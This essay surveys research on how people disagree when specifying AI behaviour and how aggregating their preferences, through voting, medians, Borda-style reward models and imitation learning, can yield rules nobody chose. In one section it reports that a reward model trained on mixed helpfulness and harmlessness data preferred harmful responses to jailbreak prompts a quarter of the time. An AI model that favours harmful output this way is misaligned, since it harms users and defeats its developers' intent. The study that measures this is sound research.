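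This reply holds when people's answers predict their later ones, as they did in the data-sharing experiment. It is weaker when each annotator compared a pair of chatbot responses only once. A dataset of such comparisons contains consistent preferences and random choices in unknown proportions, and a model of each annotator could learn some of both.

### When readers interpret the same rule differently

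People who accept the same written rules can also disagree about how to apply them. Most large measurements of this disagreement have used AI models to interpret the rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They paired the values at random and had AI models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. One request, for example, was for an exciting story about 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson.

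Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of them, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

These counts do not isolate unclear wording, because the companies train their models on different rules and the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. A better test is whether readers of a single document agree about what it permits. Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read OpenAI's Model Spec and judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

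| Evaluators | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8% |

Each pair of the three evaluators disagreed on 23% to 32% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two raters, was 0.42. Claude was the strictest, objecting to 48.1% of responses compared with 35.5% for o3, but strictness explains only part of the difference. These rates imply that Claude objected and o3 did not on about 23% of responses, and that o3 objected and Claude did not on about 10%.

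The researchers checked some of the conflicting verdicts and attributed most to different interpretations, not oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude rated it non-compliant because leaving out well-established theories made it factually inaccurate. A definition of "factual" could settle this case, but whoever wrote it would have to decide how much a parent's wishes should count.

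*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats rules for AI like statutes and tries two legal remedies for ambiguity. Five language models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in over 85% of them.

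One remedy was to give the models principles for interpreting rules, like those courts follow. A model might be told to follow the literal text, for example, or to consider the rule's broader purpose. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, models without this guidance were the least consistent or close to it. The principle that helped varied by rule.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. The researchers simulated 12 readers by giving one model 12 different principles of interpretation, then had another model revise each of five rules until the readers agreed more. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is 0 when all readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of the 12 disagrees with the rest, the entropy is 0.41.

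| Rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Respect privacy, property and reputation | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Rewriting the rules reduced entropy by 72% to 95% on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used for the revisions. For the fourth rule, average entropy fell from the equivalent of one dissenter in every conversation to one dissenter in about every twelve conversations.

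The revised rules don't always require the same thing as the originals, though. The original torture rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revised one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A neutral historical account of torture would comply with the revised rule but arguably not with the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but anyone who wanted the chatbot to actively condemn torture would have lost that requirement. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule matches its author's intention.

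They also observe that vague laws can be easier to pass, since each legislator can vote for the meaning they prefer. Operators likely find vague constraints easier to agree on for the same reason. Two partners may both sign "respect customers' privacy" and discover that they disagree only when they try to define it. Clearer wording would then reveal a difference in values that the vague wording had hidden.

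### How much better instructions could remove

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest experiment with human readers. It randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for deciding which of the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful.

| Instructions | Two people agree | Fleiss' kappa |
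|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help, and people who read it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal opinions. Detailed guidelines cut disagreement from 26.1% to 6.3%. Like the short definition, agreeing on terms alone had a limited effect on the coders' rules in the copyright experiment.

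If annotators in all three groups were equally attentive, the result also means that random slips can explain at most about 6 of the 26 percentage points of disagreement among people with no guidelines. Much of the apparent noise when people answer the same question twice may therefore come from their having no settled standard, which clear guidelines would supply.

But the guidelines changed the question from "is this hateful?" to "does this meet our criteria?" without bringing people's opinions any closer together. The annotators had no say in the criteria. Röttger and colleagues consider this approach right for a company that needs to enforce one policy but wrong for a researcher who wants to know what people believe.

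How much disagreement better instructions can remove therefore depends on what people disagree about. When people apply a rule that somebody else has chosen, detailed guidelines may remove about three quarters of the disagreement, judging by this one experiment on hate speech. The gain looks much smaller when they judge which chatbot response is better. Malaviya and colleagues raised agreement by 3 to 5 points by adding context. If their evaluators started from the 27% to 37% disagreement that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2022, that would be 8% to 19% of the disagreement, roughly in line with the 20% to 22% of diverging pairs that *Diverging Preferences* links to underspecified requests. No comparable figure exists for operators deciding what the rule should be.

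## Can combining specifications yield a rule that nobody chose?

An AI system needs one set of rules even when its operators want different things. Aggregation is any procedure that turns several people's specifications into one, such as taking a vote, averaging the answers or applying the strictest rule. It can produce a rule that none of them chose, even if everyone answered carefully and understood the question the same way.

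### Three operators and three powers

Suppose three operators set permissions for the same office assistant. Each allows two of three powers and forbids a different one.

| | Read private messages | Send messages | Delete files |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | Allow | Allow | Forbid |
| Second operator | Allow | Forbid | Allow |
| Third operator | Forbid | Allow | Allow |
| Majority vote on each power | Allow | Allow | Allow |
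| Strictest rule wins | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |

Every operator wanted the assistant to have exactly two of the three powers. The majority vote gives it all three, and the strictest-rule policy gives it none.

*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes the same problem in politics. Three voters elect a president, a senator and a representative. Each votes for a Republican for one office and Democrats for the other two, and each chooses a Republican for a different office. Democrats win all three offices, a combination that no one voted for.

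It also happens in real votes. In November 1990, about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County voted on 28 propositions, and no ballot matched the county's result on all 28. This is not very surprising, since there are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions. Three related proposals to borrow money for the environment provide stronger evidence. The county approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three.

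With only two powers, a majority vote cannot produce a combination that nobody chose. If the vote allows both, more operators allow each power than forbid it. Adding the two margins cancels out the operators who allow just one power, so more operators must have allowed both than forbidden both, which means at least one operator allowed both. The strictest-rule policy can produce a combination that nobody chose. If one operator allows only reading and another allows only sending, the policy forbids both, which neither operator chose.

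For larger numbers of powers, a simple check is to add up the shares of operators outvoted on each one. If the total is below 100%, at least one operator was never outvoted and therefore chose the whole winning combination. In the example above, a third of the operators lose each vote, so the total is exactly 100%.

In Yan's permission experiment, combining the rules by majority gives a set that some participants chose themselves. The majority chose "ask", and only 26 of the 140 rules differed. Even if 26 different people wrote those, at least nine of the 35 participants wrote "ask" every time.

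Brams and colleagues point out that even when a combination is nobody's first choice, there may be no alternative that most people prefer. Allowing all three powers matches each operator's rules on two powers, for six matches in total. Adopting one operator's rules gives only five, three with that operator and one with each of the others. Brams and colleagues prove that voting on each item separately always produces the combination with the most matches. Allowing all three powers is therefore a sensible compromise if the operators judge each power separately and mind every mismatch equally.

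A combined rule that allows all three powers serves the operators badly if they care about what the powers make possible together. An assistant with all three can read a confidential message, forward it to a stranger and delete the evidence. Each operator may have forbidden one power to prevent that, without much caring which one.

### When one answer depends on another

The three powers are logically independent, so any combination of them is at least coherent, but rules that depend on each other can combine incoherently. Suppose the operators all accept that the assistant may delete a file if and only if the task requires the deletion and the backup is adequate. They then consider a particular file.

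| | Does the task require it? | Is the backup adequate? | May the assistant delete the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second operator | Yes | No | No |
| Third operator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each operator is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the rule that everybody accepts. The assistant deletes the file if the operators vote on the two conditions and let it draw the conclusion, but not if they vote directly on whether to delete it. Two groups of operators with the same opinions can therefore get assistants that behave differently if one group votes on general rules and the other votes on individual actions.

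Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it is not a quirk of majority voting. For questions connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of answers from each person
- give everybody's answers equal weight
- decide every question by the same method
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

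If the operators vote only on the conditions, they avoid the contradiction but give up the third requirement, because they no longer vote on the conclusion. The assistant may then do something that two of the three operators think it should not.

### Averages and medians

Averaging can go wrong even with a single number. Suppose one operator wants a robot to pass 1 m to the left of an obstacle, and another wants it to pass 1 m to the right. The mean of the two paths goes straight into the obstacle.

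Adding more operators does not necessarily help. If a share p of them choose left and the rest choose right, the mean path is 1 − 2p metres to the right of the centre. That path hits an obstacle extending 0.5 m to each side of the centre whenever p is between 25% and 75%. A program that learns one path by minimising its squared distance from people's demonstrations has the same problem, because the mean path minimises that distance.

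Averages are safer for something like a spending limit. Suppose three operators want the assistant to ask before spending more than $20, $50 and $500, and each likes a limit less the further it is above or below their own. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The mean of the three limits is $190, which nobody chose, while the median is the second operator's $50.

The median also wins a majority vote against any other limit. Two of the three operators want $50 or less, so they prefer $50 to anything higher, and two want $50 or more, so they prefer it to anything lower. This result goes back to Duncan Black, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts among the foundations of the modern study of collective decisions. The median is harder to manipulate than the mean. If the third operator asks for $5,000 instead of $500, the mean rises from $190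 to $1,690, but the median stays at $50.

With an even number of operators, the median may lie between two choices. If the limits are $20, $50, $100 and $500, any value from $50 to $100 is a median, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint, $75. None of the operators chose $75, but they probably wouldn't object to it much.

The robot is different because each operator's preferences have two peaks. An operator who wants it to pass on the left would much rather it passed on the right than hit the obstacle. If one operator prefers the left and one prefers the right, every position between the two paths is a median, including the obstacle's. If two prefer the left and one prefers the right, the median is 1 m to the left, which is safe, but the mean still causes a collision.

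The median's guarantee applies to one setting at a time. Suppose three operators set rules for spending and deleting. The first chooses "allow" for spending and "ask" for deleting, the second "ask" and "never", and the third "never" and "allow". The median rule for each action is "ask", but nobody chose "ask" for both. The three powers in the first example are another case, because a majority vote between two options is the median of the votes when they are coded as 0 and 1.

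### How a reward model counts votes

Developers who train a reward model on people's choices may not think of it as holding a vote. The Bradley–Terry model, which most of them use, gives each response a score r and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 0.85 gives 70%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

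The formula assumes that one set of scores lies behind everybody's choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied what happens when this assumption is false. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model as input, such as who made the choice, what criterion they applied or how tired they were.

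They proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning a comparison with another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs and a model that can give each response any score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows why ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

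For example, suppose half of the annotators rank four responses A, C, D, B, from best to worst, and the other half rank them B, C, D, A. For each response, the table shows the total of the shares of annotators who prefer it to each of the others. The last column gives the scores that best fit these choices, with A set to zero because only the differences between scores matter.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Borda score | Fitted reward |
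|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 1 | 2 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | 1 | −0.53 |

Response C gets the highest reward, although nobody ranks it first. The reward model predicts that 63% of people prefer C to A, but only half do. A chatbot trained to maximize this reward would always give C.

C leads only because D is an option. Without D, every pair splits 50–50, and A, B and C tie. Everyone prefers C to D, so D is not a serious candidate, but including it gives C a unanimous win that A and B do not get.

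The same effect can make A win. If the data also includes two slightly worse copies of A, which everyone ranks just below the original, A beats both copies and scores 3.5, while C scores 3. No annotator has changed their mind about the original four responses. This matters for chatbots because language models readily produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the winner can depend on how often each answer appears in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but somebody has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

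Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the annotators who favour A pretend to like C less than D, all four responses tie at 1.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences.

### A compromise, or something nobody can accept

There is a good case for choosing C because it is everyone's second choice, whereas A and B are each the last choice of half the annotators. Everyone may accept a compromise that none of them proposed, and people often settle disputes this way.

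However, the rankings do not show whether C is acceptable. Suppose half of an office's customers read only English and the other half only French. A is a reply in English and B is a reply in French. C could be either of two things:

- the full message in both languages
- the first half of the message in English and the second half in French.

D is C with spelling mistakes. In both cases, English readers would rank the replies A, C, D, B and French readers would rank them B, C, D, A. The table gives plausible values, from 0 to 1, that a customer might give each reply.

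| What C is | First choice | C | D | Last choice | Average value of A or B | Average value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full message in both languages | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Half the message in each language | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The Borda count chooses C in both cases, although C is clearly the best reply in the first and useless to everyone in the second. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to ask customers whether they could accept C, or how much worse it is than their first choice.

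If the operators had compared all three paths, the Borda count would at least keep the robot away from the obstacle, because everyone would rank the collision last. The Borda count never selects an option that loses every comparison.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. Critics say it therefore rewards bland responses at the expense of distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation in which options are numbered from 0 to 1. Any option below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone, while an option from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. An option's average value equals its number, so the best option on average is 1. But the Borda count of option 1 is only 0.55, compared with about 0.9 for an option just under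 0.8. The reward model they trained closely followed the Borda count.

Many people would prefer the safer option here. The same tendency looks worse in another of their examples, a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, the information may decide whether they can afford to go. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the value of the answer by 0.05 for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 0.9 for the other 20%. Average value then rises by 0.14, but four in five comparisons favour the answer without the grant, so the reward model learns to prefer leaving it out.

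Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

### One model for two sets of instructions

Hidden context can come from differences in instructions as well as differences between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators were told to choose the more helpful and honest response for half of the comparisons and the less harmful one for the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, without labels showing which instruction applied.

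They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One response in each pair was safe, and the other was harmful. They also measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model trained on | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
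|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the ability to judge helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreaks. Neither instruction specified this behavior. Annotators judging helpfulness were not supposed to consider harm, and those judging harm would presumably have rejected nearly all of these responses.

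Still, 25.1% is close to the average of the other two rates (28%), so this looks more like a blend of two policies than an entirely new behaviour. The experiment tested only the scores, not whether a chatbot trained on them would give the harmful responses.

The researchers reduced the problem by training models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of one. When they compared responses by the bottom of the predicted range, one of these models rated the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, and judged helpfulness just as well. This is a milder version of letting the strictest rule win, because a response that does badly under either instruction gets a low score.

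### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Sometimes a majority would object to every possible choice. Suppose three operators rank the rules for deleting files as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | Never | Ask | Allow |
| Second operator | Ask | Allow | Never |
| Third operator | Allow | Never | Ask |

Two of the three operators prefer "never" to "ask", two prefer "ask" to "allow", and two prefer "allow" to "never". This is called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever rule the operators adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

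The cycle is possible because the third operator prefers either extreme to being interrupted. If everyone's preferences were single-peaked on the scale from "never" to "allow", the median rule would beat both alternatives.

Cycles may have occurred in real legislatures. In 1846, the US House of Representatives considered adding a ban on slavery in land acquired from Mexico to a bill funding negotiations. According to a reconstruction of members' preferences that Brams and colleagues use, a majority preferred the bill with the ban to the bill without it, the bill without the ban to no bill, and no bill to the bill with the ban. Brams and colleagues also show that every Condorcet cycle is an instance of their paradox, because no voter with a consistent ranking gives the set of answers that wins when people vote separately on each pair of options.

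The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns procedures that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) lists four conditions that such a procedure might be expected to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for any set of individual rankings.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, so does the combined ranking.
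- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the combined order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail.

No procedure that always produces a ranking meets all four conditions. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that a procedure that meets all four, but may produce something other than a ranking, sometimes produces a cycle that runs through every option.

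Some methods of combining preferences avoid Arrow's theorem because they don't meet all of its assumptions. The median only has to handle single-peaked preferences, rather than every possible set of rankings. The Borda count gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is why removing D turned C's lead over A into a tie. The theorem also covers only rankings, so a procedure that uses how strongly people feel can avoid it.

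*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, but B wins the Borda count with an average score of 1.4 to A's 1.2.

A routine step in preparing the data can reverse this. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before training the reward model. The model then ranks responses by the number of pairs they win, so A comes first. In this example, discarding the minority's choices changes which response the chatbot gives.

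### Ignoring a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one response to another, the Borda count always gives the preferred response a higher score. A real reward model may not, because it calculates scores from features of the text, and changing one response's score also changes others.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with only one person to explain how this can go wrong. In the version below, which uses specific numbers, each response has two features, and the person values a response at half the value of the first feature plus the full value of the second.

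| Response | First feature | Second feature | Person's value | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person prefers B to C, but the model ranks C above B, even though it is fitted to all three of the person's choices. The model has a limited amount of weight to divide between the features. A differs from B and C almost entirely in the first feature, so the model fits the choices best with nearly all its weight there. Ranking B and C wrongly worsens the fit very little because the two responses have nearly the same features.

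When several people's preferences are combined, their disagreement limits the difference in score between two responses, even if nobody imposes a limit. A large difference fits the data badly if many people prefer the lower-scoring response. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple reward model can then reverse a preference that everybody shares. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that more complex models, including small neural networks, can too.

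Large groups of annotators seldom all agree, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply the result mainly to written principles, treating each principle as a voter. A response could get a lower score than another even though it is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

These proofs show that a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens. Their examples also rely on pairs of responses with nearly identical features. A mistake on such a pair may not matter much, but it can if the responses differ greatly to a reader, for instance because one omits the word "not". Hollender and Kraiczy found that a simple reward model does respect unanimity under certain conditions, including that the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Real data will not meet this condition exactly, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing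 which pairs people compare.

### How much value can be lost

Even if a combined rule is nobody's first choice, it might serve people well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far it can fall short. They describe an ordinary reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's choices. They define a training method's distortion as

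highest achievable average value / average value that the method achieves

in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half of the value they could have had.

In their model, each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses with some randomness. A number β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

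(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The table gives this limit for several values of β, along with how often a person would choose a response worth 1 to them over one worth 0.

| β | Chooses the better response | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable. When people choose with some randomness, they are more consistent about large differences than small ones, so the share who pick each of two responses gives some information about how much people care. When people always pick the response they prefer, a trivial preference produces the same choices as a vital one, as it did with the half-English, half-French reply.

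Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse than this limit, with distortion of at least about β when β is large. Developers usually also require the trained model to stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues found that distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to produce. If the two match, a version of the method that caps extreme rewards has a distortion that grows only in proportion to β, which no method can beat by more than a constant factor. The loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Diverse preferences alone therefore do not make the method fail badly on average, although a minority can still get a poor result when the average is good.

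Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured such losses by group, using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person. When the same policy chose coffee for everyone, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, so that group got about 78% of the value it would have got from the best single policy for its members. When the policy could differ between groups, the average was 1.08.

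## Do trained systems behave in ways that no contributor wanted?

Most of the evidence that combining people's rules can produce a rule nobody chose comes from proofs and small worked examples. Studies of trained systems report three problems, only one of which is behaviour that no contributor wanted. Suppose ten people help train a chatbot that can answer a question with A, B or C.

| What the ten people accept | What the chatbot does | Problem |
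|---|---|---|
| Seven accept only A, three accept only B | Always gives A | Minority preferences lost |
| All ten accept both A and B | Always gives A | Variety lost |
| Everyone accepts A or B, nobody accepts C | Sometimes gives C | Unintended behaviour |

A chatbot that always gives A satisfies at least seven of the ten people, but C satisfies none of them. Even C may be an ordinary error, since a chatbot trained on one person's data can also say things that person rejects. To show that combining people's preferences causes such answers, researchers would have to ask each contributor which answers they accept, train one system on everyone's data and a separate system on each person's, and check whether the combined system is more likely to give answers that everyone rejects.

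No known study has done this with a deployed language model. The closest evidence comes from robots.

### Robots that learn from several people

Robots often learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records what the robot senses and does. A neural network then learns to predict the person's actions from the robot's observations. Researchers call the trained network a policy.

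A policy that can predict only one action for each observation tends to average people's different actions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that averaging two good ways to approach an object may produce a bad one. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that an imitation policy for driving may instead settle on a single dominant choice, which loses variety but may work well.

*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) reports an older experiment that measured what happens when a policy learns from a second person. The researchers trained policies on one skilled person's demonstrations of three simulated tasks. They then added demonstrations from various people, one person at a time, and retrained the policies. In the round-nut task, one person moved the robot arm across the table and then down, while another moved it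 down and then across.

| Training data | Square nut on peg | Round nut on peg | Hammer in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person only | 38.7% | 13.3% | 24.7% |
| With the most helpful addition | 54.3% | 26.7% | 38.0% |
| With the least helpful addition | 27.3% | 7.3% | 4.0% |

The percentages are success rates. In both nut tasks, adding more data from the first person helped most. In the hammer task, adding five demonstrations from one person to the original 25 cut the success rate from 24.7% to 4.0%.

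Nobody wanted the robot to fail. But the people differed in skill as well as style, and some of the added demonstrations may have been worse. Training a separate policy on each added person's demonstrations would have helped to distinguish the effects of skill and style. When the researchers removed the added actions that conflicted with the first person's, the lowest success rate recovered to 37.3% for the square nut but stayed at 4.0% for the hammer.

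Gandhi and colleagues describe many of these differences as subconscious choices, so they coached people to imitate the first person's style. New demonstrations raised success rates by up to 25% when people received live feedback, and lowered them by 20% when they did not. Coaching is reasonable if people do not care how the arm reaches the nut, but it would be a poor solution if they had chosen different routes because they wanted different things.

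### Policies that can represent several actions

Researchers have also built policies that do not have to average. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) used several specialised networks, each learning from part of the data and ignoring behaviour it could not represent. In the benchmark *Towards Diverse Behaviors* (Jia, Blessing and colleagues, 2024), a robot can pass six obstacles by 24 different routes, and the training data contain four demonstrations of each. A policy scores 0 for variety if it always takes the same route and 1 if it uses all 24 equally often. A policy that used only 12 routes, equally often, would score 0.78.

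Diffusion policies, a popular newer approach, start from random noise and remove it step by step until an action remains. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so the robot might pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next, without driving into it.

Diffusion policies often lose variety they can represent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, studied a robot that has to turn a T-shaped object by 180 degrees, where clockwise and counterclockwise work equally well. They paired every demonstration with its mirror image, so the two directions were exactly balanced. Yet across the ten policies they trained, each policy's more common direction accounted for an average of 97.6% of its attempts. Eight policies never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The more common direction varied among policies.

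This data had no majority for the policies to follow. If a system always does the same thing, that is therefore weak evidence that it learned a majority's preference over a minority's. Training normally pairs actions with noise at random. The researchers reduced the problem by pairing each action with similar noise instead, which made the rarer direction 6.0 to 14.6 times as common across three tasks.

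Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that a policy that keeps several options may still produce actions nobody demonstrated. Suppose some starting noise leads the robot left and other noise leads it right. As the noise gradually changes from one to the other, the robot's action must either switch abruptly or pass through in-between actions that nobody demonstrated. Their experiments with simulated navigation and a real robot support this explanation.

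However, averaging seems to cause little trouble on common robotics tests. On 28 benchmarks, *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that predict a single action with policies that can represent several. When both used the same network design, they performed about equally well, except on a few tasks that require high precision. In a separate test, replacing a policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 0.97 to 0.95 for pushing a T-shaped object and from 0.80 to 0.76 for hanging up a tool.

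Taking the mean did little harm because the samples clustered even where a person could reasonably choose either option. Averaging can therefore cause collisions, but such collisions do not appear to be typical. These benchmarks measure whether the robot completes the task, not whether a contributor disliked how it did so.

### When several answers are acceptable

Language models rarely face a physical obstacle between two good answers, but many questions have more than one acceptable answer. For example, if someone asks when Malaysia became independent, a reasonable answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

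Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, looked for such questions by letting people accept as many answers as they liked. They drew 107 prompts from subjects that Malaysians discuss online, including religion, language and work, and had language models write three responses to each. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged the responses to each prompt. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had support from two or more judges.

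The researchers then calculated what would happen if a developer kept only the most widely accepted response to each prompt.

| Response | Prompts where most judges accepted it | Prompts where it would be kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 79 | 57 |
| B | 80 | 36 |
| C | 73 | 14 |

C nearly disappears, although most judges accepted it for 73 of the prompts. A's lead over B may depend on how the researchers broke ties, because 44 prompts (41%) had no unique winner and judges accepted B slightly more often overall.

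The 79% figure is also less informative than it looks. Judges accepted 625 of the 963 responses they saw, or 64.9%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, the probability that at least two of three judges accepted a given response would be

3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717

and the probability that at least two of the three responses reached that level would be

3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805

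If the judges had accepted responses at random, the result would therefore have been about the same. Their written reasons are better evidence that they valued different answers. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so their study shows only that combining the judgements would reduce variety. A real reward model would also keep scores for the runners-up. The study found no unintended behaviour, since most judges supported the winning response for 106 of the 107 prompts.

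### Whose ratings and which method

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on different selections of people's ratings. The ratings came from 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who scored responses to prompts about gender on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same response gave different scores 85.3% of the time. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

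The researchers then trained seven small language models and had another model score their answers. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the emotional awareness score by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046. Training on ratings from a group that judges responses leniently may change a model less.

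The way the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces people's ratings to one number. Averaging may have beaten majority voting because an average reflects how strongly people felt. Training only on unanimous ratings probably did badly in part because it discarded most of the data.

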